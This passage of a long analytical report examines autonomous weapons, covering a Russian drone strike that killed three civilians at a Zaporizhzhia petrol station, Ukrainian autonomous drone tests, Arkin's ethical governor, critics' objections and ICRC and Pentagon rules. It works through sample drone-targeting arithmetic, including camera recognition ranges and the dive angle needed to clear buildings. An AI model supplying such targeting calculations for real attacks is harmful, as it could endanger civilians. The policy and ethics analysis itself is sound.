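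The investigators were Ukrainian, and their country has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. Nvidia, an outside party, confirmed the hardware by identifying its module in the photographs, but it did not vouch for the Ukrainian reading of the code. The evidence would be stronger if specialists from a country outside the war examined a copy of the module's contents and published the list of classes.

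The intended target is an inference, because the drone hit a wall and the list of classes shows only what the software could have selected. The crash also raises doubt about whether the software had selected a target at all. If the camera could see a propane tank, no building stood directly between them, so a drone flying straight at the tank should not have hit a wall. It may have drifted, or a wing may have clipped a corner. But it may also have been following its programmed course without having found a target yet, in which case people had made every choice up to the explosion. Rzeczpospolita describes a steep descent towards the station, which fits an attack on something the software had found, although a programmed dive would have looked the same.

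Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian drones, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though according to Rzeczpospolita she made that conditional on the findings being correct. She described the Nvidia module as the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, which is easier to establish than what one drone did in its last seconds. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) omitted the caution from its headline but included it in the text. The evidence for autonomy is still much stronger than in Libya, because the attack is known, the victims are named and somebody has read the software.

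Such evidence may be hard to get again. A drone that works as intended destroys much of its own computer, so investigators depend on duds. The Russians could also encrypt future modules, and specialists who recovered one would then be unable to tell what its camera and computer did.

### What better recognition would have changed

People chose the petrol station, so better image recognition would not have changed that choice. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if, for example, an army relies on it for fuel. Meduza, Tom's Hardware and The Insider mention no military use of this one. If the army did use it, a camera might have recorded any army trucks at the pumps when the drone arrived, but it could not have shown who had filled up the day before or how much an attack would hamper the Ukrainian army.

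The operators' information about who was at the station was also at least several minutes old. At 31 metres a second, the top speed given earlier for small attack drones, 14 kilometres takes seven and a half minutes, and the drones must have launched from behind the front line, which made the flight longer. In that time, a bus could have stopped or a queue formed at the pumps.

The software then had to find an object of the right class. If it did identify a propane tank, the label may well have been correct. But the same label applies whether the tank is full or empty, and whether it supplies an army or people filling bottles for their kitchens. It also doesn't show whether anyone is standing next to the tank. Presumably the programmers chose this class because propane burns and explodes, which makes a small warhead much more destructive and also endangers anyone nearby.

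Software could take some of those people into account. The drone would need to recognise a second class, "person", and have an instruction to break off its attack if it found anyone within, say, 50 metres of the tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Molniya as a preprogrammed tool that had been "trained in virtual reality" to track particular objects. Adding simulated people to that training should not be difficult.

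The camera would then limit how early the software could apply the rule. Johnson's measure requires eight pixels for recognition. With the 640-pixel camera and 30-degree lens from the previous section, the software could recognise a tank 1.5 metres thick from about 220 metres and a person half a metre wide from about 75. At 31 metres a second, the drone would reach the tank in seven seconds and the person in 2.4. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop and look again, so it might not have room to turn away safely. A camera with four times as many pixels across the image would let the software recognise the person from 300 metres, nearly ten seconds before impact.

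A better camera would therefore help people in the open, but not a cashier inside the shop or someone behind a wall. People who run for shelter when they hear a drone also become harder to see. An army that sends drones to petrol stations may also not want them to turn back when customers are present.

The collision with the wall was a failure of flying that better obstacle detection or a steeper approach might have prevented. To clear a 27-metre building standing 50 metres in front of the tank, a drone descending in a straight line must come down at more than about 28 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 27/50. At 10 degrees, it would hit any building of that height in its path within about 150 metres of the tank. The information needed to choose a safe angle is in a map with building heights, but not in an image of the tank alone.

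Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy died because a drone missed its target. If it had cleared the building, they might have survived, but it might then have hit the tanks and killed people at the station, perhaps more of them. The attack would therefore have endangered civilians even if everything had worked.

Heller argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, the people who chose the kinds of target it could attack made the decision to kill. That fits Zaporizhzhia quite well, because people had also picked the station, and the software could choose only among the things it found there. If the station was 50 metres across, the software's choice was limited to an area of that size. The same software could presumably search a whole district for tanks, but its operators would then know much less about where the drones might strike.

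### Plastic sheets around the tanks

Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles (nearly 390 kilometres) of anti-drone netting. People there have also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware.

This is a home-made version of the changes that have defeated recognition models in tests. If the software was trained to detect a smooth white cylinder, crooked sheets in front of a tank change the outline it has to match. Suppose the drone attacks only objects with a confidence score above 0.8, and the sheets lower the tank's score from 0.92 to 0.55. The drone would not attack that tank, but it might instead attack a water tank in the next yard that scores 0.83. Whether the sheets save lives depends partly on what the drone does when it finds no match, such as continuing to search or diving at the programmed point.

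No one has published results from the sheeting. It cannot stop a drone that flies to coordinates. Russia could also photograph the covered tanks and add the pictures to the training data, but the people of Zaporizhzhia could then rearrange the sheets, which is cheaper than retraining a model and sending it out again.

### Ukraine's autonomous attacks

In 2024, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relies on a New Scientist report. The article says that two Russian soldiers died and describes the mission as a one-off.

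Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about the test at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and the Ukrainians concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

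The quadcopters sent back no video, so nobody saw the soldiers die. At a busy front, artillery or another drone may have killed a soldier or burnt out a truck, and a later flight can identify the cause only if someone knows what was there before. Even if a separate quadcopter hit each soldier and the truck, seven of the ten remain unaccounted for. They may have crashed, missed or hit one of the same targets again. Small Wars Journal sensibly qualifies the claim with "if true", and Kokhanovskyy, as a manufacturer, has a commercial reason to advertise what such drones can do.

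Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times in 2026 that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, Tom's Hardware reports. He may have been referring to the Bakhmut test rather than a second incident. Either way, a former minister as well as a salesman has said publicly that autonomous drones killed people.

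In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still wrote that drones with machine vision could not independently distinguish targets. The Bakhmut account is compatible with this, because a drone ordered to destroy everything hardly needs to distinguish targets. As on the Korean border, anyone in the area was presumed to be an enemy, although a patrol from the drones' own side might have been there too.

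In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar describes recognition software that classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, because a person still had to confirm the target. She says the Ukrainians who saw the mistake kept the final decision with people more for safety than for ethical reasons. If so, they might stop requiring human confirmation once the software rarely confuses the two armies, even if it still cannot recognise a surrender.

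Fedorov also said that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks, but the operators of a drone without a video link know little about who was near the target. "Fuel storage" is about as broad a class as "propane tank". A depot that supplies the Russian army is easier to justify as a target than a petrol station in a city, but the people who picked the depot would have needed intelligence to know whom it supplied, because its shape would not show that.

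If the attacks in Crimea and near Bakhmut were tests, Ukraine can still truthfully say that it has no fully autonomous weapons in service. But the attacks, like the Hornet, are hard to reconcile with its policy that a person decides on every strike.

Some Ukrainian drones leave a smaller decision to software, which is when to strike. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* relays a Wall Street Journal account of three drones that flew to a Russian position at night and coordinated the timing of their attack with each other. People had apparently chosen the position, but the timing still matters because a medic may arrive while the drones are waiting.

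Fedorov wants more of this to protect Ukrainians. In the same newspaper interview, quoted in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, he said that robots and drones should do the fighting whenever possible, because "that is how we save the lives of our soldiers". But a piloted drone also keeps its operator away from the trenches, so his argument supports autonomous targeting mainly where jamming or a shortage of pilots would otherwise force Ukraine to send soldiers.

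## The case for machine judgement and the case against delegating it

Fedorov wants machines to do the fighting so that fewer Ukrainian soldiers die. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could spare civilians too, because they might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In the late 2000s, with money from the US Army Research Office, he and his colleagues designed a program called an ethical governor and tested it in a simulator. They named it after the governor that keeps James Watt's steam engine within safe limits.

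### How the ethical governor works

The governor sits between an armed robot's weapon and the software that proposes attacks. It can allow an attack, block it, or change the weapon or the release point. It cannot start an attack, so adding a governor to a particular robot should never make that robot attack more often.

The governor works from prohibitions, which forbid attacks (on hospitals, for example), and obligations, which require them ("Enemy convoys must be engaged"). Rules from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The orders for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

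Each rule has a text for people to read and a logical form for the computer. The logical form of the rule that protects cultural sites is:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" here means identified with enough certainty. If both statements are true, the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. If no prohibition applies, the governor still blocks the attack unless it finds at least one obligation. This is stricter than the law of war, which lets soldiers attack a lawful target without an order that requires it.

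In the last step, the program tries different weapons and release points and estimates the civilian deaths and damage from each. It compares the result with a rating of the target's military necessity, from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allows no civilian harm, 2 allows low harm, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 high. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration. An army would have to decide what "high" means, and people who know the plan would have to set the rating.

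### A convoy between a hospital and a block of flats

In one simulated mission, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two guided bombs finds an enemy convoy. A hospital is to the west, a block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. The convoy is inside a "kill zone" where the operators have authorised lethal force. The drone's software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it.

| Check | Condition for going ahead | Source of the answer |
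|---|---|---|
| Identification | The certainty that this is an enemy convoy is above a threshold | Recognition software |
| Prohibitions | No prohibition applies to the convoy where it is now | Position of the recognised object, and a map |
| Obligations | An order covers this kind of target | The label "enemy convoy" |
| Civilian harm | A weapon and release point keep the harm low enough | People, vehicles and buildings that sensors or maps show |

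In the simulation, the convoy passed the first three checks. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance of destroying it, and a bomb had a 90 per cent chance. The program, called the governor, rejected release points from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the flats, then found one that spared both. It allowed the drone to attack, although people in the taxi might die. In another scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural site.

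Suppose the convoy is 40 refugees in trucks, and the recognition software labels it "enemy convoy" with a certainty of 0.93. If the threshold is 0.9, the convoy passes the first check. It is still in the kill zone, and its label matches the order to attack enemy convoys. In the last check the program counts the refugees as combatants, so if there are two people in the taxi, it expects at most two civilian deaths instead of 42. It then bombs the refugees, although it still avoids hitting the hospital.

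A map can show where a hospital is even if the camera misses it, but the map can also be wrong. A governor that relied on the American targeting database would not have identified the school in Minab as a protected site.

Arkin's team acknowledged that the design rests on a "major assumption" that accurate identification will be possible in war. If the certainty is too low, the robot can move to get a better view, which helps when the problem is missing detail. The design also has an input for outside intelligence, which could supply missing context, but the team had yet to work out how to weigh it. A high threshold helps only if the certainty is reliable, and it was not in the Air Force's missile experiment.

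Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the governor, because researchers hand in such projects and hear little back. He later told Robohub that his group was using a version of it for health care.

### Why Arkin expects machines to behave better

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the report of a meeting in Geneva, includes Arkin's summary of his case. He calls his work "baby-steps" and does not claim that any existing robot is good enough. He compares future robots with real soldiers, who are sometimes frightened, badly trained or set on revenge, and who have committed atrocities in every period of history.

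His main reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may die if he waits to find out. A robot can wait, and if the man turns out to be an attacker, the army loses a machine. The robot also feels no anger or fear, can combine more sources of information than a person, and could report war crimes by the soldiers around it.

He also expects robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", which is similar to the confirmation bias behind the Kabul strike. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But software would have the same fault if its designers made it count ambiguous events as evidence of an attack.

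The argument from self-preservation is a good reason to take soldiers out of danger, but it does not show that software should choose the targets. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone can also wait without being in danger. The ICRC's summary of the meeting records the reply that remotely operated weapons could provide many of the same advantages. Distance does not prevent every human failing, though. Heller quotes a drone pilot who compared remote combat to a video game and said it could get "a little bloodthirsty".

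Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law, told the same meeting that it is easier to make an engineer in a quiet office follow the law than a soldier under fire. That seems right if the engineer's employer wants to follow the law. If the employer doesn't, a robot will carry out an unlawful program every time, while some soldiers might refuse. Two-key permission would not stop an army that holds both keys. Arkin himself mentions that armies may not want to give robots the right to refuse an order.

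He wants such robots introduced slowly, in narrow situations and alongside soldiers. He supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards but opposed a permanent ban because it might block technology that would save civilians.

### Sharkey's objection about civilians

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, argues that sensors cannot tell civilians from combatants. Like Suchman, he says that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. He told the 2014 ICRC meeting that recognition was unreliable in cluttered scenes, and that methods for judging whether a target is legitimate were "not even in the pipeline yet".

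Recognition in clutter has improved a great deal since 2014, which weakens that part of the objection. The part about legitimate targets does not depend on the quality of the camera. Nathan Wood, a military ethics researcher at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that this part misreads the law. He says distinction is a duty of the people who carry out an attack, not of their weapons. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a farmer either, so commanders use them only where they can be aimed at a military target.

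Wood thinks that recognising tanks and uniforms will often be enough in wars between regular armies. Where fighters dress like civilians, he proposes that the weapon treat each person as a civilian until that person visibly takes part in the fighting, for example by aiming a gun at friendly troops. Under this cautious rule, the weapon would not recognise lookouts or people who direct mortar fire by telephone as fighters, but he accepts this because the law protects people whose status is in doubt.

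This is the best reply to the point about definitions, because the software no longer needs to define a civilian, only to recognise an act, which is more likely to be visible. The farmer with a rifle on his shoulder would be safe, but a shopkeeper aiming at looters might not be, because the camera may not show whether his targets are soldiers or whether the quarrel has anything to do with the war. The rule would also make the weapon much less useful to an army, which usually wants to attack fighters before they take aim.

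### A drone that mistakes mops for rifles

Wood also defends some weapons that will predictably kill civilians by mistake. In his example, an army wants to destroy a command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work there, and the target is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The army can drop a bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send an autonomous drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

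He reasons that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the army would even have to choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians. He rejects the objection that the drone deliberately selects the cleaners while the bomb kills them as a side effect. In his view, the commander aims at the command centre in both cases, and the drone only follows a process, like a shell following its path.

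If the army can choose only between the bomb and the autonomous drone, Wood's conclusion is hard to resist, because a cleaner is more likely to survive the drone. But he leaves out a third choice, the same drone with a pilot watching its video. A pilot would probably recognise most of the mops. By Wood's own reasoning, the army would then have to use the pilot unless it had a good reason not to, such as a jammed radio link. His argument therefore supports replacing the bomb with the autonomous drone, but not necessarily replacing the pilot.

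The drone in the example also has no way to recognise surrender. In a note to the same article, Wood says that a weapon certain to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful, so nearly all autonomous weapons need at least a basic ability to recognise people who are out of the fight. His drone would have to recognise a soldier in uniform who has raised his hands.

### Sparrow and Heller on surrender

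Scholars disagree about whether a machine could recognise a surrender. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that doing so requires recognising an intention, because the signals differ between countries and kinds of military unit. Heller replies that the law requires only a clear outward sign, such as raised hands or a white flag. A soldier who secretly wants to give up but keeps his rifle remains a lawful target, and one who raises his hands is protected even if his enemies distrust him.

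Sparrow adds that some soldiers pretend to surrender, so a weapon would also have to judge whether a soldier really intends to. Heller doubts that people can do this. If they could, he argues, soldiers would have stopped pretending long ago, since it usually exposes them to fire. A machine with no fear of death could hold its fire until the soldier reached for his gun.

Heller is right that the law does not require mind-reading. A clear sign can still be hard to see from a fast drone because the image lacks detail, as the earlier calculations about raised arms showed. Engineers can work on that problem, but there is little evidence yet of how well they have done. Wood's evidence that machines can already recognise surrender includes the claims made for South Korea's sentry guns, which nobody has tested publicly.

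Wounded soldiers are a harder case, because an injured man may be unable to give any sign. Wood points out that courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available at the time. A pilot flying past at high speed is not expected to notice what an infantryman in the trench would hear and see. Applied to machines, this standard could reward an army for buying a poor camera, because the army would have less information to answer for. The duty to choose weapons that spare protected people limits this loophole, but only if a better weapon was available.

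### Better eyesight without better judgement

Critics can also accept that machines will see better than people but deny that machines can judge. Heller quotes Elliot Winter, a legal scholar whom Wood lists among the critics, as writing that machines observe faster and at higher resolution than people, and that their recognition has reached human level. One piece of evidence is a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy.

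A product in a photograph is much easier to recognise than a muddy uniform under a tree. Even a system that recognised every uniform would only be labelling images correctly. Christof Heyns, a law professor who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, argued that war also requires common sense, an understanding of other people's intentions and an ability to see where events are heading.

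Human Rights Watch gives an example in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. Heller says a machine could do well if the guns look like toys or if the mother shouts something clear, which it could translate faster than a foreign soldier could. If the guns look real and she says nothing useful, he concedes that a person would be better at recognising that the children are playing.

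Heller then makes the example more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die. The fighting is loud, and the boys are 15. Such a soldier may well shoot, so Heller thinks critics compare machines with an ideal human who does not exist.

This criticism is fair, but it does not show that the machine would do better. In the drone-image test by Wu and colleagues, people inferred situations much better than the best general model, but they were not under fire. Nobody has published the same test with exhausted soldiers. Such soldiers might score below the model, but smoke and noise might also lower the model's score. Heller's view that machines will eventually follow the law better than people is still a forecast.

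He also relies heavily on precision. A precise weapon hits what it aims at and kills fewer bystanders, but even a tiny drone that kills only the person in front of it can still select the wrong person.

Proportionality requires another kind of judgement. Winter suggests comparing the number of civilians an attack would kill with the number of people it would save. If an attack would kill three civilians and save ten soldiers, a computer can compare the two numbers. Estimating how many soldiers it would save is harder, because that depends on what the enemy would have done without the attack. Heller doubts that such a comparison is always possible, and adds that soldiers also find the proportionality test very hard.

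Sassòli, who would welcome an agreed formula, told the ICRC meeting that the value of a target changes constantly with the commander's plans and the enemy's moves. A machine would need continual updates on both. He called this the most serious legal argument against weapons that act alone for long periods, and it would apply even if the software were perfect.

### Context from the commander before launch

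The weapon may not need information about the plan if the person who launches it knows the plan. According to Wood, commanders should decide where to use a weapon based on what it does reliably, what it does badly and which civilians it might misidentify as targets. A weapon that can't reliably distinguish tanks from bulldozers could be acceptable in an empty desert but unlawful near a building site.

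Navies have worked this way for decades. Heller describes how a helicopter can drop a Mark 46 torpedo after a sonar contact, leaving the torpedo to attack any submarine it finds within range. During the Cold War, the American CAPTOR mine lay in deep water and fired a torpedo when it recognised the sound of a Soviet submarine. Neither weapon judged whether an attack was justified, because people had already decided that any enemy submarine in the area was a target.

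This is a convincing defence as long as the commander's information is still correct when the weapon strikes. Suppose civilians enter an empty area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one group has entered after t hours is:

1 − e^(−t/10)

| Time since the commander checked | Chance that civilians have entered |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2% |
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 10 hours | 63% |
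| 24 hours | 91% |

A torpedo that searches for a few minutes is therefore very different from a drone that patrols for a day. The information also goes out of date faster in some places than in others. No one lives in deep water, but a road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by one o'clock.

Sharkey told the ICRC meeting that, before an attack, a human should think about the target or choose one from a list that a program has drawn up. He would also accept a program that selects a target for a human to approve, if the human has enough time. He considers it too dangerous to give people only a short time to veto an attack, or to leave them out entirely. The Maven officer who accepted one output after another formally had the power of approval, but hardly took the time that Sharkey requires.

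### Sparrow's objection about responsibility

Sparrow also argues that if a weapon chooses its own targets, it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what it does. At the ICRC meeting, Heyns considered who might be held responsible. The commander may say that he had permission to use the weapon and could not foresee what it would do. Each programmer probably wrote only part of the software. Courts have hardly tested whether they can hold a manufacturer liable, and a state can pay compensation but cannot go to prison. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Heyns warned that if responsibility is spread over all of them, it may disappear.

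Wood replies that the person who launches the weapon remains responsible, because he chose it knowing its faults. Heller also thinks the supposed responsibility gap is much exaggerated, and sees no great difference in criminal responsibility between autonomous weapons and human soldiers. This reasoning works for the drone that mistakes mops for rifles, since the commander expects three to five civilian deaths and has to justify them.

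It is harder to hold a commander responsible for errors that nobody expected in that particular attack. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 50 launches. A commander who launches one has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding this mistake, and he may sincerely say that he did not expect it. But a ministry that buys 1,000 of them should expect about 20 such mistakes if all are launched. Whoever approved the weapon could predict that some launches would go wrong, though not which ones. Much of the responsibility therefore belongs to the people who set the acceptable error rate, provided somebody measured the weapon's actual rate.

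A court may still find that none of them committed a crime, because criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent. People who make honest mistakes are often not guilty of a crime for the same reason. States could narrow the gap by naming in advance a person who must answer for each weapon's errors. That would be fair if the person had the weapon's test results and the right to refuse to use it, but Sparrow's objection would be justified if the person had neither.

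Heyns also thought machines would have one advantage, because they would record everything they did. But the records may not survive if a drone explodes on its target.

### Asaro's objection about dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, thinks it would be wrong to let machines kill even if they followed the law. He told the ICRC meeting that only another moral agent can decide whether there is enough reason to take someone's life. He considers any killing without meaningful human control arbitrary, because an algorithm cannot understand what a life is worth. Heyns made a similar objection, describing a machine as "bloodless and without morality or mortality".

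Heller answers that people make the decision when they choose the kinds of target, as they did before the Zaporizhzhia attack. He adds that much of modern warfare treats victims the same way. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below, and neither does a gun crew returning fire on an enemy battery located by radar.

Asaro had already addressed artillery. He accepts that gunners do not pick out each victim, but says that a person still chooses the target and understands the weapon and its likely effects. An autonomous weapon that searches a large area for a long time is different, because nobody may have considered the place where it finally strikes. The difference is small, however, if someone launches the weapon at a trench he has just been watching.

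Some critics say that being killed by a machine is worse for the victim than being killed by a person. Heller points out that a person under fire usually can't tell whether a human or a computer chose the target. Some victims might prefer a machine that cannot hate them or ignore their pleas. Both sides are speculating, since little is known about what people in that position would want.

Asaro makes a more practical point about mercy. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but doesn't require them to. A soldier may let an enemy run away because the battle is over or because the man looks about 16. Arkin's governor can hold fire on a lawful target if no order requires the attack, but under an order such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", it has no way to determine that a particular convoy no longer matters. Programmers could add exceptions for the cases they foresee. People also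 show mercy in cases nobody foresaw, although they commit unplanned cruelties too.

The two sides disagree partly about whether results can settle the matter. Heller quotes philosophers who would oppose a robot even if it obeyed the law perfectly, and he admits that he cannot refute them if they reject his starting point. Sparrow, by contrast, accepts that there would be a strong case for autonomous weapons if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, whatever their other faults. If autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000, it would be hard to tell the 9,000 people who survived as a result that using soldiers would have been more dignified.

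Asaro doubts that this would happen. He says supporters have to show that the benefit is likely, not just possible, because once the technology spreads, nothing guarantees that armies will build only the careful versions. The cheap drones that reached Zaporizhzhia give his doubt some support. An ethical governor takes time to develop and makes a weapon attack less often, so an army that cares little about civilians has no reason to install one.

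### Objections that would survive perfect recognition

Software that correctly labelled every visible object, uniform and gesture, at any distance, would completely resolve some of these objections but barely weaken others. The table also includes artillery and landmines for comparison, because Heller and Wood often reply that older weapons have the same faults.

| Objection | With perfect recognition | Artillery and mines |
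|---|---|---|
| Sensors miss uniforms or raised hands | Falls | Shells and mines detect neither |
| Looks do not show who is a civilian | Stands where fighters wear ordinary clothes | Applies to both |
| Machines cannot weigh military advantage | Stands | Applies to mines; for artillery, a commander can weigh it shortly before firing |
| Nobody is responsible | Stands, but for fewer deaths | Weak for artillery; stronger for mines that lie in the ground for years |
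| A machine cannot grasp what killing means | Stands | Applies to both, though a person aims the artillery |

Perfect recognition would only partly answer Sharkey's warning that enemies will learn to trick the software. It would identify a wooden tank as a decoy, but it would not detect the ammunition inside a real ambulance, a trick that also fools soldiers.

The comparison with older weapons shows that some critics are inconsistent if they accept artillery and reject every autonomous weapon, but it does not show that autonomous weapons are acceptable. Heller writes that states have used comparable weapons for decades without significant ethical objection. That may be true of torpedoes but not of anti-personnel landmines, which most countries have banned because they kill whoever steps on them, long after the people who laid them have left.

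An autonomous weapon can resemble either artillery or a mine, depending on how its operators use it. A drone that searches a trench for ten minutes, while the people who launched it still know who is there, is much like an artillery shell. The same drone waiting beside a road for a month is more like a mine, even if its camera correctly identifies everyone who walks past.

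## Proposed limits: the Red Cross, the Pentagon and the 2026 Geneva conference

In 1907, states agreed that some naval mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them. A 1980 protocol restricted landmines, and a 1996 revision required fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could stay live. Most states decided that this was not enough, and in 1997 they completely banned anti-personnel mines, which are set off by people. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remained legal.

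The ICRC wants to divide autonomous weapons in the same way, by whether they target people or objects. The current version of its position paper, from December 2025, recommends two bans and a set of limits on the weapons that remain. A treaty would also settle the dispute over which of these limits existing law already imposes.

### The two bans

The first ban covers weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, so a commander needs to know what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception could change the result. The ICRC compares using a weapon without this knowledge to firing blind. The rule guards against distribution shift and adversarial images, and would have kept the Air Force's overconfident missile detector out of any weapon.

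How much other recognition software the ban would cover is less clear. The ICRC says weapons that use machine learning are likely to be unpredictable, especially if they keep learning after someone has activated them. Nobody can fully explain why a neural network labels something a tank, so a strict reading would ban almost every weapon that recognises images. But the ICRC also writes that users need only "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the effects. Engineers might be able to show that a model that no longer learns finds tanks in open desert and rarely marks anything else. A treaty would have to specify whether such evidence is enough. The milder reading seems more workable because it sets a standard that manufacturers' weapons can be tested against.

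The second ban covers weapons that target people. The wording the ICRC proposed in August 2026 includes any weapon triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". A gun that reacts to warmth and movement would be illegal even if its software had no label for a person. This rule deals with missing context rather than missing detail. The ICRC also fears that police forces would use such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

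The ban would also rule out Wood's cautious weapon, which attacks only people visibly taking part in the fighting. If forces used a bomb instead, more civilians could die. The ICRC's best answer is that armies and armed groups may modify or misuse these weapons once they exist, and a cautious setting is easy to change.

The ban would still leave some people exposed. A drone that targets tanks has a vehicle as its target profile, so it still detects a tank when the crew has climbed out and is standing on the hull with raised hands. The proposed wording would allow engineers to add software that recognises people in order to spare them, but would not require it.

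According to the ICRC, the ban fits current practice, because armies use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. The drone maker's account of the test near Bakhmut, if true, contradicts this. The ICRC also argues that bans work best when states agree on them before anyone uses the weapon, as they did with blinding lasers. If armies have begun to attack people with autonomous drones, it may already be too late for such an early ban.

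### Limits on weapons that attack objects

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons, but only within strict limits. Each limit guards against a different failure, and each leaves some risk.

| Proposed limit | Failure it guards against | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | A truck looks the same whether it carries soldiers or refugees | The software mistakes a bulldozer for a tank |
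| Short duration and small area | The commander's information goes out of date | A family arrives within minutes |
| Few strikes | The same recognition error happens many times | The first strike hits the wrong object |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Most detections are false when real targets are rare | Civilians are there and nobody knows |
| A person who can watch and intervene | The software misses something that a person would notice | Jamming, too little time, automation bias |

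The limits on duration and area work together. Suppose civilians enter each square kilometre on average once every ten hours, and a weapon searches A square kilometres for t hours. The chance that at least one group has entered is:

1 − e^(−At/10)

The risk is 5 per cent for one square kilometre and half an hour, and 99 per cent for ten square kilometres and five hours. Halving the area reduces the risk as much as halving the time. A treaty that limited only the time would therefore achieve little if armies bought faster drones that searched more ground in the same time.

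The limit on the number of strikes matters because copies of the same software make the same mistakes. If a target profile for army trucks also fits school buses, a drone with one explosive charge can destroy one bus, but 50 such drones can destroy 50. The limit therefore has to cover the whole operation.

Restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would bar them from attacking a hotel full of troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. An army could still attack either one with a weapon that a person has aimed at that particular building or bridge, so the rule would hinder the army only slightly unless jamming or speed prevented a person from aiming the weapon.

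The ICRC wants human supervision wherever it is feasible. Where it isn't, the ICRC would require the weapon to be able to destroy or disable itself. This would stop a lost drone from remaining a danger on the ground, as a mine does, but it would not correct a mistaken identification before the attack. The ICRC also says existing law may already require a commander to choose a different weapon if it would let someone intervene to spare civilians. The same reasoning favours a pilot over the drone that mistook mops for rifles.

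### The Pentagon's directive

The US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban any of these types. The Pentagon last reissued it in January 2023. It requires designers to let the people who use a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when it applies force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and no one has to approve each target. Campaigners want a stricter standard, which they call meaningful human control.

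The directive relies mainly on testing and review. A weapon must work as expected under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. One exception is supervised weapons that protect a base or ship by shooting at incoming objects.

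Testing can reveal distribution shift if the testers include enough different conditions. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 independent trials in a row without a mistake, because a weapon with exactly that error rate would pass 3,000 trials only 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To reach the same confidence in each of the eight combinations of day or night, snow or no snow, and camouflage or no camouflage, they would need about 24,000 trials. They would have to run most of these in a simulator, which may not resemble the battlefield closely enough.

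Even 24,000 perfect trials would show only that the weapon recognises army trucks. Whether a particular truck is a lawful target would still depend on the commander's information. The directive leaves that judgement to him, whereas the ICRC would restrict him to targets whose status rarely changes.

### The revised targeting doctrine

In June 2026 Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It also says that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

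The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and says commanders remain responsible. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

It also expects AI to check whether data from several sources agree. Targeting experts told Bloomberg News that software could check planned targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check would do more to supply missing context than a sharper camera would, and it might have revealed the school in Minab.

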